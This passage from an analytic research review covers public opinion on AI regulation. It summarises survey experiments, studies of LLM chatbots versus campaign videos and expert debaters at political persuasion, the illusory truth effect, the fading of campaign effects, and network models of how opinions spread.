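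Safety mattered most. Proposals that put safety first won roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first won roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Proposals also won more often when they gave authority to governments rather than companies and when they set international rather than national rules, but these gaps were about a quarter as large. Americans shared the preferences for safety and for government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People rated even the less popular features above the middle of the scale, so those who chose safety were not rejecting regulation designed to promote innovation.

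A campaign can use these results to see which proposals would start with an advantage, but not whether an argument would make someone value safety more. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for safety among people who thought AI was risky. This doesn't show that raising fears would raise support for safety rules, because people who already see AI as risky may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers didn't try to make anyone more afraid. The proposals also concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, and none of their features corresponds to the choice between federal and state rules in the American dispute over preemption.

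*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, in which almost 6,200 Americans read five quotations from public figures without being told who had said them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man". A passage by OpenAI's Sam Altman on scientific progress got 38% agreement, and one by the White House adviser David Sacks on cutting red tape so that American companies can win got 35%. The fewest people, 32%, agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps to fund Leading the Future, that developing AI is a moral obligation.

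This test measured preference and had no control group, so it can't show whether any quotation changed people's minds. It also compared statements of very different strength. It is easy to agree that engineers should have morals, and harder to agree with Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made. Altman's milder praise did better, which suggests that the industry's messages lose some support through exaggeration.

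Toscano and Stone also told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three randomly assigned positions on AI, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for limiting state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in other states. Because of the random assignment, the differences show how a position affects people's answers. But respondents knew almost nothing else about the candidate, and Toscano and Stone warn against taking reported vote changes too literally. The institute had also publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey.

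### Chatbots against campaign videos and expert persuaders

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether chatbots, which can answer each person's objections, are more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no advantage. In their first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised the share who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a newer Claude model, or slightly more so on one measure.

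A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found a different result in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On the same tuition policy, four models released by mid-2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models had an effect of 13.6 points and the video 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank. The researchers took the video's effect from the 2025 study instead and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. Their second experiment tested newer models and did not include a video.

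*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in live text conversations about ten British policies. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win bonuses. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Extra coaching, including practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

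The figures from these studies are not directly comparable. The expert comparison measured the average distance people moved, whereas the tuition percentages are the share of people who supported the policy. Suppose a conversation moves one person from 45 to 58 and another from 20 to 33. Both move 13 points, but only the first crosses the middle of the scale and becomes a supporter.

### Why the results differ

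Newer models may be better persuaders, but the experiments also differed in how much the chatbots wrote and what they were up against. In the first experiment of 2025, chatbots were told to use simple language, listen and build rapport, and they typically wrote 258 words over a whole conversation. In the first benchmark experiment, they wrote 614. In the expert comparison, they wrote 294 words per reply, and the median conversation had six turns. The opponents ranged from a recorded video to a debater replying live.

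Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of this volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while AI sent much longer replies in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. Human and AI groups that made more claims tended to persuade more. AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and a campaign that limited its chatbot to short text messages might lose that advantage.

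The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. This could matter in a debate about frontier AI because few voters can check claims about what a model did in a safety test.

The benchmark complicates this explanation, because Chen and colleagues told half of their chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information. The information instruction made no clear difference overall, but it reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Adding facts evidently doesn't make every model more persuasive, at least not on every issue.

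### Changing a mind and getting a signature

A campaign may care more about what people do than about what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. About 15,000 people took part in two experiments. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

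The researchers found no clear relation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the chatbot combine several techniques, such as appeals to emotion and concrete plans for acting, raised signing by 23.7 points.

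The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. On the 0-to-100 scale, a conversation might move a doubter from 40 to 50 without getting her to sign, and get a signature from a supporter who stays at 80. A poll would show the doubter's shift but not the supporter's signature. Since most Americans already say they want more AI regulation, a safety group may gain more from asking supporters to act than from giving them more reasons to agree.

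In contrast to these increases, Battiston and colleagues found that people were less willing to sign petitions after two of their speeches. But those speeches discussed AI in general, and participants were only later offered a choice between petitions with rival positions. The chatbots asked participants to sign one particular petition, responded to their objections, and then gave them a form to fill in on the spot. People may be more likely to sign when they are asked directly than when they are given a general argument.

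### Do the results apply to AI rules?

None of these chatbot studies shows how far a conversation can move people on frontier AI regulation. The two studies comparing chatbots with videos covered immigration, the minimum wage and transgender rights. The petition closest to the topic opposed facial recognition, which uses AI but has little to do with safety tests for the most capable models. In the expert comparison, the researchers report their main results for all ten British policies combined and draw no conclusion about AI rules.

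There are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects on opinion about AI rules. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat greater among people who knew less about an issue, and few voters know much about audits or incident reports. The advantage was also greater among people who were initially less favourable to the position the AI argued for. This may be partly because someone at 80 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 20 points but can fall by 80. The public already leans towards regulation, so a chatbot arguing against strict rules may be able to shift opinion more than one arguing for them. This is only an inference, but an experiment could easily test it.

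AI regulation also differs from the other issues because the companies that build the chatbots have a stake in the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Their experiments give no evidence that any developer has done this.

### Who would see the message, and how long it would last

The researchers in these studies paid people to read, watch or chat. In the expert comparison, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation. A real campaign has to win that attention first, and Chen and colleagues tried to do so in 2025 with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of about 0.9%.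 If a campaign invited 100,000 people, 0.9% of them accepted, and each of those moved 13 points, the average opinion among the 100,000 would rise by about 0.12 points.

Low take-up of this kind may matter more than labels. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human, and Chen and colleagues found no difference in how much it persuaded them. Requiring campaigns to disclose their chatbots might therefore do little to protect people who have already started talking to one, but it could reduce the number who start. People who distrust political messages from AI can close the window or ignore the invitation, and a study of paid volunteers will mostly miss them.

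Advertisements also work less well outside a study, because people look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's measured effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers then estimated that an advertisement costs $100 per persuaded voter and a chatbot between $48 and $74, assuming that the advertisement keeps 1% of its effect and the chatbot keeps all of it. They acknowledge that the second assumption may favor the chatbot. If the advertisement keeps 14%, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and if the cheapest chatbot also keeps only 14%, it costs about $340. Which method is cheaper depends almost entirely on a guess about people who aren't paying attention, because the experiments measured the effect on people who were.

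The effects shrink further over time, but by very different amounts. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. In the meantime, the United States had held a presidential election and the German government had fallen. In the tuition experiment, both the chatbot and the video kept a little over half of their effect on a five-point scale after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when persuaded by AI than by professional canvassers, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable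 effect on a new donation.

Participants in the speech and tuition experiments received one message from one side, apart from anything they came across in daily life. An advertising campaign would have reached them again within days, and its opponents might have reached them too.

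## Repeated messages, fading effects and opposing replies

Campaigns usually repeat their messages, partly because the effects fade, and their opponents reply. Psychologists and political scientists have studied repetition, fading and replies mostly with trivia, election advertisements and older policy disputes, so applying their results to frontier AI rules takes some inference.

### Why familiar claims seem truer

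People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate how true those statements and some new ones are, and on average they rate the repeated ones higher. The most common explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

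Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Here g is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of ratings for repeated statements are above the average for new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The estimate includes a correction for small studies, which reported suspiciously large effects, perhaps because researchers left some disappointing results unpublished.

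Repetition increased belief in true and false statements about equally. It also worked when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same, although few studies tested this. A campaign could therefore reword its advertisements and probably still benefit from repetition. The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), and Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read social media posts more cautiously.

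How people first process a claim strongly affects whether repetition makes it seem truer. The effect of repetition was 0.47 when participants had only read the statements passively, but 0.10, and not distinguishable from zero, when they had judged whether each statement was true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for advertising claims. Someone half-watching an advertisement about AI is probably closer to the passive readers.

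### Does repetition work for opinions?

Campaigns on AI rules repeat both facts and opinions. "State AI laws differ from one another" is a factual claim, while "Washington should set a single standard" is an opinion. There is much less evidence that repetition works for opinions than for facts. About 55 articles cite an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues as showing that it works for social and political opinions. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) point out in *That's just like, your opinion, man* that the experiment's result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

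In one of Riesthuis and Woods's own experiments, 186 people sorted statements into topics such as sports or history and politics, then played Tetris for five minutes. They then rated how truthful the old statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated social and political opinions 4.83 on average if they had seen them before and 4.71 if they had not. That difference is equivalent to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

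In another experiment, 185 people saw the same material but first labelled each statement as a fact or an opinion. Repeated political opinions then scored 4.18 and new ones 4.14, a difference that could be due to chance. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that people are less swayed by repetition when they think about what kind of claim they are reading.

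All of these ratings measure perceived truth rather than support for a policy. A voter at 70 on the scale from no new rules to strict rules might hear ten times that regulation will hurt start-ups, come to believe it, and stay at 70 because she cares more about safety.

### Why the gains shrink

Repetition also helps a campaign by reaching people who missed the message the first time. Suppose each round of advertising reaches a random 30% of voters. The first round reaches 30 people in every 100. The second reaches 30 too, but 9 of them have already seen the advertisement, so it adds only 21. The third adds about 15 and the sixth about 5. In practice new viewers run out even faster, because people who watch a lot of television see the advertisement repeatedly while others never see it.

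Each repetition of a message also adds less to its effect on a viewer. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* summarises research in which people saw some statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose most the second time people saw a statement, and later repetitions added little.

A message can lose support if it is repeated too often, which advertisers call wear-out. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, played the same argument to students up to five times. Agreement rose at first and then fell, and the students thought of more objections when they had heard the argument most often. This is probably because the first repetitions help people understand an argument, while later ones bore or irritate them and give them time to find fault.

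### How long campaign effects last

The clearest field evidence that persuasive effects fade comes from a Texas election. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in early 2006 as it spent about $2 million on television and radio advertisements. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, that the researchers randomly chose when the advertising would start in 18 of 20 media markets and how much television airtime each would get. They also surveyed voters every day.

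Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. The heaviest television advertising raised it by about 6 points, while radio had no clear effect. A week later the television effect was −0.17 points, practically zero. J-PAL calculated that the heaviest television advertising cost less than $5 per persuaded voter, but it is good value only if the election takes place in the week the advertisements run.

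How much an effect fades in one week is hard to measure precisely. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives an interval of −2.95 to 2.61 points for the later Texas estimate. The best guess is that the original 4.73-point effect vanished, but half of it could have remained, since about 2.4 points is still within the interval.

Kalla and Broockman combined the Texas result with others in a review of 40 field experiments on advertising, mail, phone calls and canvassing. The table gives the average effects on voters' choices, in percentage points.

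| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

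Close to a general election, campaign contact persuaded about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's nine further experiments with a canvassing organisation also found an average effect of zero. They call the immediate effect of early contact clearly positive, but that is a little too strong because the interval around their estimate includes zero unless they exclude one study with several disappointing results.

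Their explanation is that voters in a general election already know the candidates' parties and have heard most of the arguments. On a ballot measure, people vote directly on a law, with no party label beside it. The ballot result is therefore more relevant to a campaign about AI rules, at least while voters don't simply adopt their party's position. But a ballot campaign needs to hold its gains only until voting day, while a campaign for the FRONTIER Act would have to keep up public pressure through months of committee hearings and amendments.

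Well-made advertisements can also have small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, repeating the test every week. The effects stayed small regardless of who sent or received the message. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which summarises research for campaigners, reports that the advertisements slightly changed how much people liked a candidate but had no significant effect on how they planned to vote. Later *Errata* correct eight errors in the paper without changing its conclusions.

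Online advertising has produced similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose where to run digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, then compared official vote counts. The effect on the Democratic vote share was very small. None of these studies concerned AI. Nearly all the advertising promoted or attacked candidates, and voters often have firmer views about candidates than about model audits.

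### A formula for fading effects

A simple formula shows what fading does to a campaign that keeps repeating its message:

new effect = share kept × old effect + effect of one message

Suppose a campaign sends one message a week, each message moves opinion by 2 points on the 0-to-100 scale, and half of any effect fades each week. A week after the first message, 1 point remains, and the second message brings the effect to 3. The next messages bring it to 3.5, then 3.75, and it levels off at 4, where the 2 points lost each week equal the 2 points each new message adds. If the campaign stops, the effect falls to 2 points after a week, 1 after two weeks and 0.5 after three.

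The ceiling is the effect of one message divided by the share that fades each week, here 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. In the next table, each message still has a 2-point effect, and only the speed of fading changes. The last column assumes the campaign had reached its ceiling before it stopped.

| Share kept each week | Effect after four weekly messages | Ceiling | Effect four weeks after the last message |
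|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | Almost zero |
| 50% | 3.8 points | 4 points | 0.3 points |
| 75% | 5.5 points | 8 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 6.9 points | 20 points | 13.1 points |

When effects fade quickly, a campaign achieves nearly all of its possible effect with the first few messages, and the rest of its budget only maintains that effect. Persistence matters much more when effects fade slowly. After four weeks, the effect in the table's best case is less than three times that in the worst case, but its ceiling is more than seven times as high.

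Measured rates of fading vary even more widely than those in the table. The best estimate from Texas is that nothing remained after a week. In the college tuition experiment, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks, which means about 87% was kept each week if it faded steadily. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested kept 1.9 of 12.9 points after about ten months, or roughly 96% a week. At that rate, the total effect of a 2-point message repeated weekly would level off at about 50 points, which would push someone who started at 70 past the end of the scale.

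That impossible result exposes two weak assumptions in the formula. The first is that an effect fades steadily, when it may drop quickly in the first days and then leave a small remainder for months. The second is that the tenth message works as well as the first. Suppose instead that half the effect fades each week and each message is only 80% as strong as the one before. The total rises from 2 points to 2.6 after the second message, stays at 2.6 after the third, and then falls to 2.3 and 2.0, even though the campaign continues.

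### When the other side replies

Opposing messages can cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman cite earlier experiments in which people who heard both sides of an argument were much less affected by either side's framing, and often not affected at all. In a debate on AI, one side might frame regulation as protection from dangerous systems and the other as a gift to China. A voter who hears both at once can weigh them against each other and against what she already believes.

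Kalla and Broockman's evidence counts against the simplest version of a popular explanation for weak campaign effects, which is that each side's advertising works but the other side's undoes it. Most of the experiments randomly chose which individuals to contact, and a rival campaign could not have aimed its replies at those individuals without knowing who they were. Any difference between contacted and uncontacted voters should therefore have survived, but close to general elections there was almost none. Rival arguments may still have mattered by reaching everyone before the experiment began.

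Messages that arrive days or weeks apart have a different effect from messages that arrive together. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people read competing arguments in different orders and with different delays. One experiment was about the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law. Arguments that people read at the same time neutralised each other. When there was a gap, most people gave more weight to the recent argument because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had evaluated the first argument carefully as they read it tended to keep their first opinion and resist the reply.

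The fading formula reproduces the main result. Suppose a safety group's ad moves a voter up 2 points and an industry ad moves her down 2. If she sees both on the same day, she ends where she started. If she sees the industry ad a week later, only 1 point of the first ad's effect remains, and she ends 1 point below where she started. The industry gains only because its ad ran later. This gives both sides a reason to save money for the last days before a vote, although the best schedule also depends on what the opponent does.

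The formula also shows why a stable poll doesn't prove that advertising is useless. If both sides send a 2-point message every week, the safety group's messages keep support for rules 4 points higher and the industry's keep it 4 points lower, for a net effect of zero. If the industry side then runs out of money, support is 2 points higher after the safety group's next message and continues to rise towards 4. A pollster might credit the increase to the latest advertisement, when it happened because the industry side stopped advertising.

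Replying to a false claim is risky because the reply usually repeats the claim and makes it more familiar. But Ye and colleagues found that when people got a clear sign at the first encounter that a statement was false, they later rated it as slightly less true than new statements (g = −0.18). The kind of sign seemed to matter. Telling people afterwards which statements had been false worked well, while simple labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect, though each finding rests on only five to seven results. If an advertisement claims that the FRONTIER Act would license AI models, opponents of the advertisement would do better to say plainly that this is false than to call the claim controversial.

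### Warnings in advance

A campaign or a regulator can warn people about a message before they see it, instead of answering it afterward. The warning is meant to make people more critical by telling them that someone is trying to persuade them.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning about chatbots. The 3,208 American participants each talked to a chatbot that argued for a political position. One experiment covered housing policy and the other covered 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read the warning, which explained that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The paper, dated September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

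The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with an interval of 37% to 60%. The benefit looks smaller when measured in points. People who got no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position, and the warnings reduced this by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because persuasion varied a lot between topics, and each method weights the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbots mostly argued against participants' starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway.

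In the second experiment, also telling some participants which position the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, so they seem to have made participants wary of this particular kind of conversation.

These results are more encouraging than those for simple AI labels, which made no difference in the tuition experiment. The warning may have worked better because people learned from it that the chatbot might be trying to change their minds, which they could not learn from a simple label. The studies used different models and topics, so this explanation needs a direct test, but it suggests that a law requiring campaign chatbots to disclose their purpose would protect voters better than one requiring them to disclose that they are machines.

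Warnings may be less effective against repetition. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues reviewed, telling people that some statements might be false did not significantly weaken the illusory truth effect, whether the warning came before they first saw the statements or before they gave their final ratings. Asking people to judge each statement as they read it helped more, but that protection seems to wear off after about two days.

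Both sides of the AI dispute could use advance warnings. A safety group might tell voters that AI investors are paying for upcoming advertisements, and Leading the Future might warn them about Anthropic's donations to its opponents. Orchinik and Rand tested neither kind of warning, and they measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. In a real campaign, a voter might read the warning in September and see the advertisement in late October, when the warning's effect may have faded too.

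## How opinions spread through personal networks

People who see a campaign's advertisements then talk to friends, relatives and colleagues. How far the effect spreads through a population depends heavily on how people respond to one another. Modellers have proposed several rules to describe these responses.

### DeGroot's averaging model

The best-known rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who set it out in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own. In symbols,

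x(t+1) = W x(t).

Here t counts the rounds, and x(t) lists every agent's opinion in round t. W is a table with one row and one column for each agent. The entry in row i and column j, Wᵢⱼ, is the influence weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1 because the weights are shares of the agent's next opinion. Multiplying W by x(t) computes all the weighted averages at once.

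Suppose A is a well-known local figure. B and C both listen to A but not to each other. Their opinions are on the usual 0-to-100 scale.

| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Starting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 90 |

In the first round, A moves to 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 44. B moves to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50, and C moves to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 62. Repeating the calculation gives these opinions:

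| Round | A | B | C | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| 1 | 44 | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 54.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 51.3 | 2.6 |

All three are heading for 50, although the plain average of their starting opinions is 60.

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) gives two conditions that together guarantee consensus. First, every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, as B and C influence each other through A. Second, the network must not make opinions cycle forever. Two people with opinions of 20 and 90 who each fully adopted the other's opinion would keep swapping them. If the first condition holds, one agent who gives some weight to its own opinion is enough to prevent this. The first condition also rules out agents who never change their opinions.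 *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) shows that a few such agents can shift the opinions on which the others settle.

### Why the three agree on 50

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and each agent's weight in it is its network influence, c. These influences add up to 1 and satisfy

cⱼ = c₁W₁ⱼ + c₂W₂ⱼ + … + cₙWₙⱼ.

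An agent is therefore influential when influential agents listen to it. In the example, A's influence is 0.5, and B's and C's are 0.25 each. A's value fits the equation, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The consensus is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 90 = 50.

This weighted average stays the same in every round. After the first round, for example, it is 0.5 × 44 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 62 = 50. Once all the agents agree, the weighted average equals their shared opinion, so that opinion must be 50.

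Campaigners who knew these weights would start with A. An advertisement that raised A's opinion by 10 points before the conversations began would raise the final consensus by 5 points, while the same 10-point increase in B's opinion would raise it by 2.5.

The example also suggests one reason measured persuasion fades. After the advertisement, A starts 10 points higher but ends only 5 points higher, because B and C pull A back while moving up 5 points themselves. A researcher who followed only A would report that half the effect had disappeared. In a network of 1,000 equally influential people, everyone, including the viewer, would end up only a hundredth of a point higher. Forgetting is a simpler explanation for the fading in the persuasion experiments, but researchers can't distinguish the two explanations without also questioning the participants' friends.

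### How quickly people agree

How quickly people reach agreement depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a pattern of opinions grows or shrinks each round. The largest is always 1 and belongs to full agreement, which persists once people reach it. The others in the example are 0.6 and 0.2.

Each round multiplies A's distance from the consensus by 0.2, so it falls from 30 points to 6 and then to 1.2. The gap between B and C shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 0.6, because each keeps 60% of their own opinion and takes the other 40% from the same person. After ten rounds that gap is about 0.1 points. In larger networks too, the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value determines how quickly opinions converge, because it corresponds to the disagreement that fades most slowly.

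A round in the model does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. Two colleagues might discuss AI every day and two cousins only once a year, so it is easier to use the model to compare how fast opinions spread in two networks than to predict when they will change.

### Well-connected people and accurate beliefs

When all contacts are mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. Someone with 500 contacts has ten times the influence of someone with 50. When the weights are unequal, the number of contacts can be a poor measure of influence. Golub points out that attention from a single highly influential person can be enough to make someone influential. For example, a little-known safety researcher could have a lot of influence if a popular broadcaster relies on her.

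A few very influential people can also make a population's beliefs less accurate. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) modelled people who begin with independent, imperfect estimates of some fact and then repeatedly average them. As the population grows, the consensus approaches the truth only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If one commentator's initial estimate always makes up a fifth of the consensus, a fifth of his error remains however many people join the discussion.

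How quickly people agree is generally unrelated to how accurate their shared opinion is. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that giving extra weight to popular contacts may even speed up agreement while making it less accurate.

These results apply best to questions with a true answer, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. How strict the rules should be is partly a question of values, so a consensus of 50 is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The assumption that people's estimates are independent is also doubtful when many of them get their first impression of AI from the same news story.

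The order in which people form opinions also matters. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who form their beliefs one after another instead of all at once, and the earliest have too much influence on the rest. Society can then settle on the wrong answer or never agree. This model may be closer to the AI debate, which many Americans joined only as the issue became more salient in 2026.

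### Why similar friends slow agreement

People tend to associate with others like themselves, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, worked out how much it slows agreement in the averaging model. With two groups, the gap between their average opinions follows a simple formula:

gap after t rounds = hᵗ × starting gap.

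Here h measures homophily. It is 0 when people ignore group membership in choosing contacts and 1 when all their contacts are in their own group. For two groups of equal size, h is the share of a person's contacts inside their own group minus the share outside it. Someone with nine contacts inside and one outside has h = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the table, one group starts at 80 and the other at 40.

| Contacts in own group | h | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 5 rounds | Gap after 10 rounds |
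|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16 | 0.4 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 0.8 | 32 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 32.7 |

Having more friends doesn't help people reach agreement faster if the mix of friends stays the same. In *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (2008), Golub and Jackson consider a person with nine friends of her own type and one of another. If she doubles both numbers, friends of the other type still provide only 10% of the influence on her, so agreement comes no faster. A social media site could therefore give everyone more contacts but slow agreement, by making it easier for people to find others like themselves.

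Golub and Jackson estimate that a large population of n people takes log(n) ÷ log(1/h) rounds to reach consensus, to within a factor of two. For a million people, this is about 62 rounds when h is 0.8 and 131 when h is 0.9. These numbers are much higher than one would expect from the table because the formula counts rounds until opinions are so close that one person's effect on the consensus is detectable.

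Golub and Jackson use beliefs about the Iraq war to show how long a factual disagreement can last. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%, so the gap narrowed only from 38 points to 34. Separate social circles could explain why the gap persisted, but so could people's reluctance to accept facts that embarrassed their party.

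Slow agreement between groups can also cause a wrong decision. Suppose 100 people vote on whether the FRONTIER Act would license AI models, and the correct answer is no. Before any discussion, 24 of the 60 people in a larger community are right, as are 36 of the 40 in a smaller one, so a majority would vote correctly. People in the larger community have 10% of their contacts in the smaller one, and people in the smaller community have 15% of theirs in the larger one. If everyone has many contacts and adopts the average of their beliefs in each round of discussion, confidence in the right answer in the larger community rises from 40% to 45% after one round, 49% after two and 52% after three. After either of the first two rounds, all 60 of its members would vote for the wrong answer and outvote the smaller community. After the third, everyone would vote correctly.

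### News that needs one contact and action that needs several

Some things, such as the news that the FRONTIER Act exists, can spread through a single contact. Modellers call this simple contagion because it resembles the spread of an infection. Golub and Jackson found that extra contacts speed up this kind of spread, while homophily doesn't affect it. The reverse is true when people form opinions by averaging those of their contacts. Two communities could therefore hear about the same AI incident on the same day and still disagree for years about what to do.

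In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that many behaviours need reinforcement from several people to spread. Someone may join a protest only after two or three friends have joined, because protesting takes effort or is risky, or because she doubts one person's judgement. They called this complex contagion.

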